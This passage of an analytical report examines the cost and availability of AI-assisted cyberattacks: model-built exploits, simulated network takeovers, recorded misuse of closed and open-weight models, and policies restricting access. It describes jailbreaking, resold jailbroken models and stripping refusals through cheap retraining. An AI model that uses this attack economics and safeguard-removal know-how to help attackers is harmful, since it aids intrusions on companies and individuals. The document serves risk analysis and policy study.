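Mythos Preview's 18 crashes cost about $2,200, or $122 each. Its eight complete exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, including failed attempts. An earlier Anthropic test found a similar difference. Several hundred attempts with Opus 4.6 cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits from flaws in Firefox, while finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one. The low price of finding flaws can therefore make attacks seem cheaper than they are.

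The Anthropic team also tested models on 18 Firefox fixes. Mythos Preview built eight exploits, Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. This test was easier than Epoch AI's because the models attacked one component of Firefox instead of the whole browser.

### A simulated company network

An attacker who wants to steal a company's data or hold it to ransom usually has to get through a network of many machines. The AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network is Zero Energy. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists reviewed the network's design, and nobody deliberately left a way in.

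*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its median cost was $429 and it took 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A real attack would probably be harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had no security team watching it and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off.

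A security team could make a large difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100 per cent in simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent in tests of avoiding detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. GPT-6 Astra did not break into any fully hardened targets. If defenders stopped half of all attacks, the inference cost per success would roughly double, from $168 to $336. The risk of getting caught might matter more to the attacker than the added expense.

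### Compared with experts and criminal gains

These costs are low compared with expert labour. The figures Pesoli and colleagues used for checking software flaws imply a rate of $100 to $250 an hour. The table shows how much of an expert's time the same money would buy.

| Result | Cost of running the model | Expert time for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploit with GLM-5.3 (Ament and colleagues) | About $1,000, after preparation | 4 to 10 hours |
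| Windows exploit with Mythos Preview (Xiao and colleagues) | About $2,000 | 8 to 20 hours |
| Control of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin) | $168 | 40 to 100 minutes |

Xiao and colleagues write that software companies' update schedules assumed that an expert would need weeks to turn a fix into an exploit. One 40-hour week would cost $4,000 to $10,000 at these rates, and few people had the skills to do the work. Finding a new flaw could take even longer. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes attackers spending "many months of costly human effort" on a single flaw. Three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, would cost $50,000 to $125,000.

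Attackers also save time, which matters because an exploit of this kind is worth much less once users have updated. In a 2020 analysis cited by Xiao and colleagues, attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. Mythos Preview built its eight Firefox exploits in about 12 hours. Even a fast system for updating Windows computers typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of a company's machines.

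The rewards that software companies pay for reporting flaws give some idea of what a flaw is worth. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* lists results for 103 known flaws, of which GPT-5.4 triggered 39. Five of those 39 had carried rewards of $55,000 each, and triggering each one cost between $1.87 and $17.99 in inference. Nobody could have collected the rewards this way, because the flaws were already known. A criminal would also still have to turn the crash into an exploit, but even if that step cost another $2,000, the total would be less than 4 per cent of the reward.

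A criminal can also use one exploit against many people, so a $1,000 exploit that reached 10,000 victims would cost ten cents per victim. A network attack needs a new run for each target, but the gain can be much larger. If a successful break-in earned $50,000, an attacker paying $168 per run would break even if about one run in 300 succeeded.

At these prices, inference would still be a serious expense for an amateur with under $1,000, but not for Zhang's hypothetical five-person criminal group, which has at least $50,000.

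### When a better model matters more than money

Some of the same experiments also suggest that more money doesn't help much if the model isn't good enough. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 trying to break into Google's Chrome browser with GLM-5.3, enough to pay for about 100 Firefox exploits at $1,000 each, and never succeeded. They caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have worked.

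The Windows tests are weaker evidence than the table may suggest. Opus 4.8 failed in all 63 attempts to build a complete exploit, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. If each attempt cost about $250, as Mythos Preview's did, a complete exploit could cost as little as $5,000. This limit is rough because repeated attempts on the same flaw aren't independent, but it means that spending more on a weaker model might sometimes work.

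In OpenAI's tests on Linux, GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, built 948 working exploits, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same supporting software. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a select group of approved customers.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the main limit on attacks using published fixes is now "just a few thousand dollars and API access". But for complete Windows exploits, API access was much harder to get than the money. Their exploits came from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to trusted partners, and they tested the public models with safeguards off.

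The safeguards on public models are getting harder to bypass. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had the same independent chance of succeeding, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get one answer from GPT-6 Astra, and two or three to get one from GPT-5.6 Sol. The extra tokens would cost little. But an attack on a network needs many answers, and each failed try could alert OpenAI, which applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

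An attacker can avoid these safeguards by using an open-weight model, which may be good enough for some of the work. Axios reported that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on finding known flaws, higher than both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored lower than both on building exploits.

The limit that matters therefore depends on the target. For an exploit like those in the Firefox study, an attacker can download a suitable model and needs about $1,000 per exploit, plus the skill and money to prepare. For a network as well protected as Zero Energy, the limit is access to the strongest closed models without their safeguards. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, as Barry estimates, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about June 2027. By then a run might cost even less than $168, so price may never be the main limit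 on attacks against such networks.

### Searching thousands of programs or targets

The total cost can still be high when an attacker searches widely. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which the company's cyber model confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and wrote fixes for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or an average of $1,279 per exploit according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

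Zhang's criminal group, with at most $1 million, couldn't afford this run. If its price fell 13-fold in a year, the rate Emberson and Roodman found on benchmarks, the run would cost about $92,000, which many such groups could pay. But searching a thousand programs as difficult as OpenBSD, which Anthropic searched for just under $20,000, would cost about $20 million now and $1.5 million after the same price fall.

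Few criminals need 948 exploits, though. Ten would cost about $12,800 at the average price, although a smaller search might cost more per exploit. Large searches are more useful to a state that wants to break into many kinds of systems, or to a seller of exploits.

Cheaper searches for software flaws also help defenders. Mozilla argues that attackers have long had an advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw, and that this advantage shrinks as finding flaws becomes cheap for everyone. A software developer also needs to search only its own programs. But publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it, as the Firefox tests showed, so defenders benefit fully only if users update quickly. Ament and colleagues do not say which side gains more overall.

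When criminals search for victims, by contrast, each additional target is usually worth less than the one before. Suppose a criminal ranks companies by the expected gain from attacking them. The first is worth $100,000, the second $50,000, the third $33,333, and the nth $100,000/n. The criminal attacks every company whose expected gain is more than the cost of a run.

| Cost per run | Companies attacked | Total spent on runs | Expected profit |
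|---|---|---|---|
| $168 | 595 | $100,000 | $597,000 |
| $16.80 | 5,952 | $100,000 | $827,000 |

When the price falls tenfold, the number of attacks rises tenfold, but the criminal's profit rises by only 39 per cent. Nearly all the new targets are companies that weren't worth attacking before, and small firms often have little money for security.

These figures are invented and leave out labour. If each attack also required $500 of labour, such as negotiating a ransom, the same price fall would raise the number of companies attacked only from 149 to 193.

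## What recorded misuse shows

Most of the costs in the two sections above come from tests and invented examples. Records of real misuse show which access paths people took and occasionally hint at whether price mattered to them.

### Misuse of closed models

Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for using Claude in malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is about 16 a week, but far fewer people could be behind them, because one group can open many accounts, as the distillation campaigns showed.

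Anthropic sorted the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The resulting list of techniques shows what the account holders did, but it can't show what they spent or whether another model had already refused to help them.

In another case, Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets. TechInformed reports that a few of the attempts succeeded. The group could presumably have afforded to run an open-weight model on its own chips, where no developer would see it. It instead used a closed service, perhaps because Claude was better at the work, and Anthropic caught it. TechInformed also reports that Google found malware in 2025 that queried a language model while running, though Google called some of this activity experimental.

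In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied what criminals write about AI. They collected 97,895 AI-related threads from underground forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. Most of the AI that forum users had adopted was mainstream and legitimate. ChatGPT came up more than any other product the researchers searched for, while WormGPT, a jailbroken model advertised to criminals, never appeared in more than about 25 threads at a time.

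People who could already program used AI to check for errors and write ordinary code. Beginners got little out of it and preferred ready-made attack scripts. An AI developer has almost no grounds to block a request for ordinary code, so the experienced programmers faced hardly any access barrier on a closed model.

Safeguards did seem to hinder more openly criminal uses, and Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that they were helping to keep new kinds of harm from growing. Some people tried to get around the safeguards by paying for access to jailbroken models. An earlier study cited in the paper examined 212 services selling such access and found that they relied on only eight underlying services.

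People can misuse a closed model without bypassing its restrictions if it has few of them. In early 2026 users of Grok's image generator, which is built into the social network X, made sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent.

### Misuse of open-weight models

The best-documented misuse of open weights is making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making these images. Research cited by Hughes and colleagues found that abuse communities retrain models themselves, partly to get around built-in restrictions.

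This is strong evidence that access matters. These people wanted output that restricted models would not produce, and having the weights let them remove the restriction. Low cost also helped, because the kind of retraining they used works on consumer hardware, and far fewer people could have done it if it had required a data centre.

The evidence from cyberattacks is weaker. In August 2026 Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an agent is a model combined with software that lets it use tools, and the software can be open source even if the model is closed. So the description "open-source AI agents" alone doesn't establish that the attackers ran an open-weight model privately.

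A case from October has the same problem. According to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a newsletter, Microsoft attributed a compromise of the software company ConnectWise to a group aligned with China. The group used ARTEX, an open framework for automated security testing, against more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 systems, making about 2,900 login attempts a minute. Although the framework is open, it could have been running any model.

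### Why counts by path can't be compared

Each of these cases came to light in a different way.

| Case | Access path | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 832 banned Claude accounts | Closed model | The developer |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Closed model | The developer |
| Jailbroken models for sale | Resold access | Researchers |
| Synthetic child abuse images | Modified open-weight models | Researchers and child-protection groups |
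| Attack on Taiwan's government | Open-source agents, model unclear | A security company |

A developer can search its own records for misuse, but it has no such records when people run a downloaded model privately. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Hugging Face can count the downloads but can't tell what anyone did with the files. Investigators found the abuse images because the images circulate, but someone who uses a private model to plan a break-in or debug malware may leave no evidence of the model's use.

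The size of this visibility bias is easy to underestimate. The number of recorded cases on a path is

recorded cases = N × d

where N is the number of people misusing that path and d is the chance that somebody detects and reports each one. Suppose 1,000 people misuse closed models and 2,000 misuse private ones. If the chance of detection is 40 per cent for the closed models and 1 per cent for the private ones, the public record will contain 400 closed cases and 20 private ones. Closed models would seem to account for 95 per cent of misuse when they really account for a third.

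The bias also distorts trends. If half of the 1,000 people on closed models switched to private ones, the record would shrink from 420 cases to 225, even though nobody had stopped misusing AI. The spread of capable open-weight models could therefore look like a success for safeguards.

Correcting the counts would require a good estimate of d for private use, and there isn't one. The same 20 private cases would imply 400 misusers if d were 5 per cent and 20,000 if it were 0.1 per cent.

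Forum posts avoid part of the problem, because people can discuss a private model as easily as a closed one. But the forum study excluded, by design, state agencies and serious organised crime, the attackers with the most skill and money to run a model privately. Security companies also publish reports on misuse, but they have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, as Hughes and colleagues point out.

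### Polls of US adults

Surveys can measure how many people experience cyber incidents even when nobody knows which model an attacker used. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and again in September. Edelman reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one (*US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*).

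How much this tells us depends on how large an increase the polls could have detected. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a similar poll in October with 2,015 respondents. If the June and September polls each had about 2,000, the smallest rise they would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at a 90 per cent confidence level, is roughly

2.5 × √(2p(1 − p) / 2,000)

where p is the share of adults affected in June.

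| Share affected in June | Smallest detectable rise | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 3.7 percentage points | 12% |
| 10% | 2.4 percentage points | 24% |
| 2% | 1.1 percentage points | 55% |

The first row uses a Pew Research Center (2025) finding that 32 per cent of US adults had experienced at least one of six kinds of online scam or attack in the past year. The other rows are for rarer incidents. All the thresholds would be somewhat higher in practice, because pollsters weight the answers to match the population, which makes the results less precise.

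The polls could therefore probably rule out a large jump in common incidents such as card fraud, but they could have missed a rise of nearly three million victims for an incident that affects 2 per cent of adults.

If Ipsos asked about the past year, the June and September answers covered mostly the same period. A 50 per cent jump in attacks in the three months between the polls would then have raised the yearly total by only about 12 per cent, roughly the smallest change the polls could detect even for common incidents.

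It also matters whether a survey measures attempts or losses. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found in the spring that about nine in ten US adults had encountered an attack or attempted scam, while 17 per cent had lost money to one. The share who have encountered an attempt has little room to rise, even if cheap AI doubles the number of scam messages each person gets.

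Polls of individuals also miss most attacks on companies and governments. In its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), the insurer Resilience notes that researchers have documented a ransomware operation that AI agents ran from start to finish, but it expects losses from such attacks to lag behind the attacks.

One estimate does show a steep rise. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeats a post on X in which an organisation called Rand Group puts the yearly rate of cyber incidents at almost 10,000, up from 3,500. The post connects the rise to the launches of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but the timing alone can't show that either model caused it. It is hard to give the figure much weight without knowing what Rand Group counted as an incident. Still, it doesn't contradict the polls, since a few thousand more attacks on organisations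 would hardly show up in a survey of 2,000 people.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates the poll results to 7 October. The poll took place in September, before the most alarming weeks of the year and soon after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, so attackers had had little time to use them.

### Black October

On 21 and 22 October 2026, so many serious software flaws became public that people began to call the episode "Black October". The most important was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that attackers could use to run their own code on a server. The flaws were in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites.

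Defenders found these flaws with closed models. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, discovered them separately with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AI helped find a practical way to exploit one of the two, which a human audit had found in 2024. PHP's maintainers had left that flaw alone because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

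Details of the flaws then leaked early. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit in action, and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours before the agreed time. PHP's maintainers released the official fix a day early, but attackers were already using the flaws by then.

The flaws caused real harm, but much less than the number of vulnerable websites might suggest. Silcock gives an estimate that they affected over 70 per cent of the internet, and many organisations took their sites offline as a precaution. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who took full control of 25 servers. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) reports attacks on the pages that administrators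 use to manage Palo Alto Networks' security products.

GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code, disclosed another flaw that week. The flaw was 12 years old and had the maximum severity score of 10 (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). Someone then tried to use it against Alpine Linux, which makes a widely used operating system. Alpine rebuilt its server and found that updating GitLab alone had not removed the weakness (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026).

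The models known to have found the PHP flaws were closed, and the people using them were defenders. The Hacker News calls the exploit in the 25-server attack AI-assisted, but the attacker could have built it with a closed account or a downloaded model, or adapted an exploit that somebody else had leaked. The episode is therefore not evidence about open weights. Price doesn't explain it either, because the attackers got their head start from mistakes in how several organisations handled a secret.

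### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. Lambert thought existing trends in attacks would have accelerated, without a sudden jump. The main evidence was GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered about as capable as Mythos at cyberattacks. More than a month after Z.ai published its weights, there was little public sign of change.

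Lambert had been somewhat more cautious in the spring. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he accepted that an open model as strong as Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares about open weights, which had concerned more hypothetical risks.

On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mostly stood by the claim but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software, and that some AI safety researchers had described the danger reasonably. So far, Lambert wrote, the chaos had mostly affected companies that run large digital products and had not brought down public infrastructure.

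Lambert also stressed that finding a flaw is only one step towards harm. To use Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

Lambert's claim has held up so far, but a month was a short test. Saxe, who considers open-weight models the greater danger, worries that attackers will use them to find unknown flaws "in the shadows". If that is happening, little public evidence would appear at first, because neither the model's developer nor the software's maker would know. But attackers eventually have to use the flaws, and victims sometimes notice. The longer capable open weights are available without a clear rise in damage, the stronger Lambert's case becomes.

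### Whether cost played a part

None of these cases shows that a fall in the price of inference made an attack possible. The forum study comes closest to showing what criminals think about cost. Many people asked for free access to jailbroken models, so some were either short of money or unwilling to pay for a tool they didn't trust. Others had tried running open models offline and found that they were weaker and slower and needed a lot of computing power. For these users, a closed service was the better option even though its developer could ban them.

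People on the forums also resold OpenAI credit. Buyers may have wanted a lower price, or access through an account that nobody could trace to them. Comparing the resellers' prices with OpenAI's would help to tell which. Anyone who paid more than the official price was probably paying for access.

AI has caused the most disruption in large-scale, low-profit schemes such as social media bots and search-engine fraud. This fits the expectation that cost matters most when each attempt earns very little. But criminals had largely automated this work before language models arrived, so they may have adopted AI simply because it was easy to add.

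Developers already have better evidence, because they know what each banned customer paid. Suppose Anthropic published the spending of the 832 accounts, and most had used under $50 of inference. A tenfold price cut would have saved most of them less than $45, so price would be an unlikely reason for anyone to start or stop. If many had spent thousands of dollars, or had repeatedly hit a spending limit during an attack, cheaper inference would probably have led to more attacks.

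## Policies for new access paths

Most access-path policies delay a path's opening or make it more expensive to use, and few close one permanently. There is little evidence of how well they work, because most are less than a year old and attackers don't report which ones hindered them.

### Giving defenders a model first

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited the closed path to a small group of users. The first users included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, along with about 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In an announcement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

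The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5, which filters security questions. Someone who wants help with an attack has to wait longer, until another access path offers the same ability without the filters. About 200 organisations had access in the meantime, and a thief would have needed only one careless partner's account, so it is hard to judge how well Anthropic restricted access.

A government can close a developer's access path much faster. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users worldwide, citing a reported jailbreak. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was but complied within hours. Two weeks later the department let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 was still unavailable on 1 July. Such an order cannot disable a model that people have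 already downloaded, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the order.

### Delayed and tiered open-weight release

Z.ai itself chose to delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during training. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and at first limited its most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai published the weights on 28 August under a licence other than the MIT licence. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash is under the MIT licence. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for holding back weights.

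The access path therefore opened two weeks late. Z.ai had promised to use the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards, but simple techniques still got past them in most of Fasano and colleagues' tests.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a systematic, tiered approach to deciding how openly to release a model. A developer would open a model only as far as tests showed that the risks could be managed. A weak model could go straight to public download, while a more dangerous one might be limited to vetted researchers. They object that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, with hardly any testing.

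A tiered system needs tests of what an attacker could get the model to do by retraining it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

Stages between a paid service and a full download would also help. In a split deployment, the user runs part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. This slows every answer, and attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A developer could instead publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, roughly 100,000 times as many.

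### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Trained refusals leave the knowledge in the model, and an attacker who trains the refusals away can use it. If the data was filtered, the attacker has to teach the model the missing subject.

Casper and colleagues review experiments on filtering training data. In one of the most encouraging, led by their co-author Kyle O'Brien, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model. The resulting model withstood thousands of steps of retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training usually fail within dozens of steps, and the best ones withstand several hundred when outside researchers attack them.

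Thousands of retraining steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The radicalised researcher in Zhang's profile, who has less than $1,000, could afford that. Collecting good material to retrain on may be harder, but Casper and colleagues are unsure how much of an obstacle this is.

Filtering has other limits too:

- **Material supplied later.** O'Brien's filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. A model that can search the web may find such material itself.
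- **Uneven results.** Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics. Wallace and colleagues found that one filter had no useful effect on gpt-oss.
- **Lost knowledge.** O'Brien's filter also removed many harmless documents. The problem could be worse in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless calls filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Filtering could rank first without being very durable, because most alternatives fail within dozens of steps.

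A filter also doesn't affect other developers' models. Several open-weight models already score higher than biologists on SecureBio's tests, and people can keep using them. Filtering a new model therefore limits attackers only if the unfiltered version would have been more useful to them than the models they can already download.

### Guarding weights and checking customers

Protecting a model's weights closes off theft as an access path. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) includes among its safeguards chips with a sealed area that protects the weights while the model runs. It is hard to know how much protection has improved since RAND's 2024 study, because a state that steals weights has a strong reason to hide the theft.

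For most kinds of misuse, a model needs protection only until an open-weight model catches up. But a state that wants to stay level with the best American models would keep trying to steal each new one.

Customer checks make a closed path harder to access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they use their models most capable of building exploits. Checking a few hundred organisations is much easier than checking millions of ordinary accounts. The distillation campaigns Anthropic described show that many fraudulent accounts can get through ordinary checks.

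### Slowing rival developers

Measures against distillation try to prevent a rival's model from being built. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic had taken by October. Anthropic stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract, and separated its models from one another more strictly. The US government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation by then.

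Some evidence suggests that such measures work. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not by the 26th. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. However, GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as its predecessors, and a model of that size could easily be late for other reasons. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and says it performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the safeguards delayed the release of GLM-5.5 more than they delayed Z.ai in reaching that level of capability.

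Chinese developers are also adapting by finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' answers, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

**The chip rule of November 2026.** The US already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing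 power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

The threshold is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that work together as one system count as a single site, so a company can't stay under the threshold by dividing its order between them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

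The rule therefore affects training much more than use. Kimi K3 needs at least 20 H200s, so a Chinese company could run 37 copies of it abroad without reaching the threshold. An attacker who rents eight chips to run a downloaded model is far below the threshold.

So far, the evidence for a delay consists of forecasts. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing power.

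If Moonshot released models yearly instead of every six months, the average lag would grow by about three months, assuming each new model is 64 days behind when it comes out, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. The average lag is that initial lag plus half the time between releases, so it would rise from 64 + 91 = 155 days to 64 + 182 = 246 days. The increase would be larger if the models also came out further behind.

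### Which rules cover open-weight models

| Rule | Does it cover open-weight models? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, but small later changes to a model usually fall outside it |
| US voluntary review of new models (2026) | Reportedly not so far |
| US export control on model weights (2025) | No, and the US has since withdrawn it |
| US chip rule (November 2026) | Only by slowing the companies that train them |
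| China's measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes, but mainly to control content |

The EU has the broadest rules. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice recommends safety measures before release for both open and closed models. But Gomes points out that training away a model's refusals takes so little computing power that whoever does it doesn't become responsible for the model under the Act. Small models can also stay below the 10²⁵ threshold.

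In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before release. The Next Web reports that the resulting framework covers certain closed models. The earlier export control on weights also applied only to some advanced closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In May 2025, the government announced that it would not enforce the broader rule containing that control, and the chip rule formally removed it.

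American rules therefore deal most directly with models whose developers can still withdraw them.

### When a rival path is good enough

Restricting one developer does little if a rival access path is as good and as cheap. Sivesind argues that GLM-5.2 had already made the restrictions on Mythos pointless by June 2026. The main evidence is a test by the security company Semgrep, which measured how well AI systems find a common flaw that lets users see other people's data. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 per cent, and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, scored between 32 and 37 per cent.

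This test doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos, because Claude Code is a different product. It also covered only finding flaws. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. By June, attackers had a good alternative to Mythos for finding simple flaws, but in August they still didn't have an equal one for building difficult exploits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that defenders had six to twelve months before comparable offensive abilities became widely available. Sivesind thinks they had less than six weeks. The exploit scores fit Amodei's estimate better.

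The chip rule is stronger in this respect because it affects every Chinese developer at once, but Amazon's Ergo is American. Even if no Chinese company published weights again, the lag at release would increase only from about two months to about six, as long as Amazon or someone else kept releasing models as good as Ergo.

### What a delay of a few months is worth

Delaying a new access path can prevent damage, although critics sometimes dismiss delays because the capability will spread anyway. If an open model would cause $10 million of damage a month, releasing it four months later prevents $40 million of damage, even if the monthly damage afterwards is just as high.

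The delay is more useful if defenders use it to make permanent fixes. Suppose they can repair 20 per cent of the remaining flaws in important software each month.

| Delay | Flaws repaired before the path opens |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 11% |
| Four months | 59% |
| Ten months | 89% |

On these invented figures, a delay like Z.ai's achieves little, and the first four months of delay help more than the next six. A hospital that never updates its computers is no safer after the path opens, however long the delay was. Delay also helps less against biological weapons, because nothing like a software update can make people immune to a new pathogen.

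Inference also gets cheaper while the path is closed. At Emberson and Roodman's rate of 13-fold a year, a six-month delay cuts the cost of running the path by a factor of about 3.6. For attacks that need many runs, the path may therefore be more useful from its first day than if it had opened on time.

### The case against restriction

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights can make AI less safe. Most countries can't train advanced models, so they either download someone else's or send their data to a foreign service. If governments restrict downloads without offering a supervised alternative, some people will turn to unofficial copies and others to providers outside Western regulation. This makes their activity harder to monitor and their countries more dependent on foreign companies.

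There is evidence that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 6,400 chips, over eight times the threshold in the new rule. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

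These figures don't measure a restriction's overall effect. Smugglers charge for the risk they take, so even a restriction that people evade raises costs, and some buyers will give up. An employee who breaks an office rule to write emails faster is also weak evidence of what a criminal would do. Gomes's argument is more persuasive for ordinary users, who would lose a legal source of AI, than for attackers, who already prefer to avoid supervision.

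Gomes also argues that restricting downloads misses the real weakness, which is that anyone who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards. Researchers did this to OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But a company that offers retraining can inspect the examples, test the result and close the account, none of which it can do once someone else has downloaded the weights.

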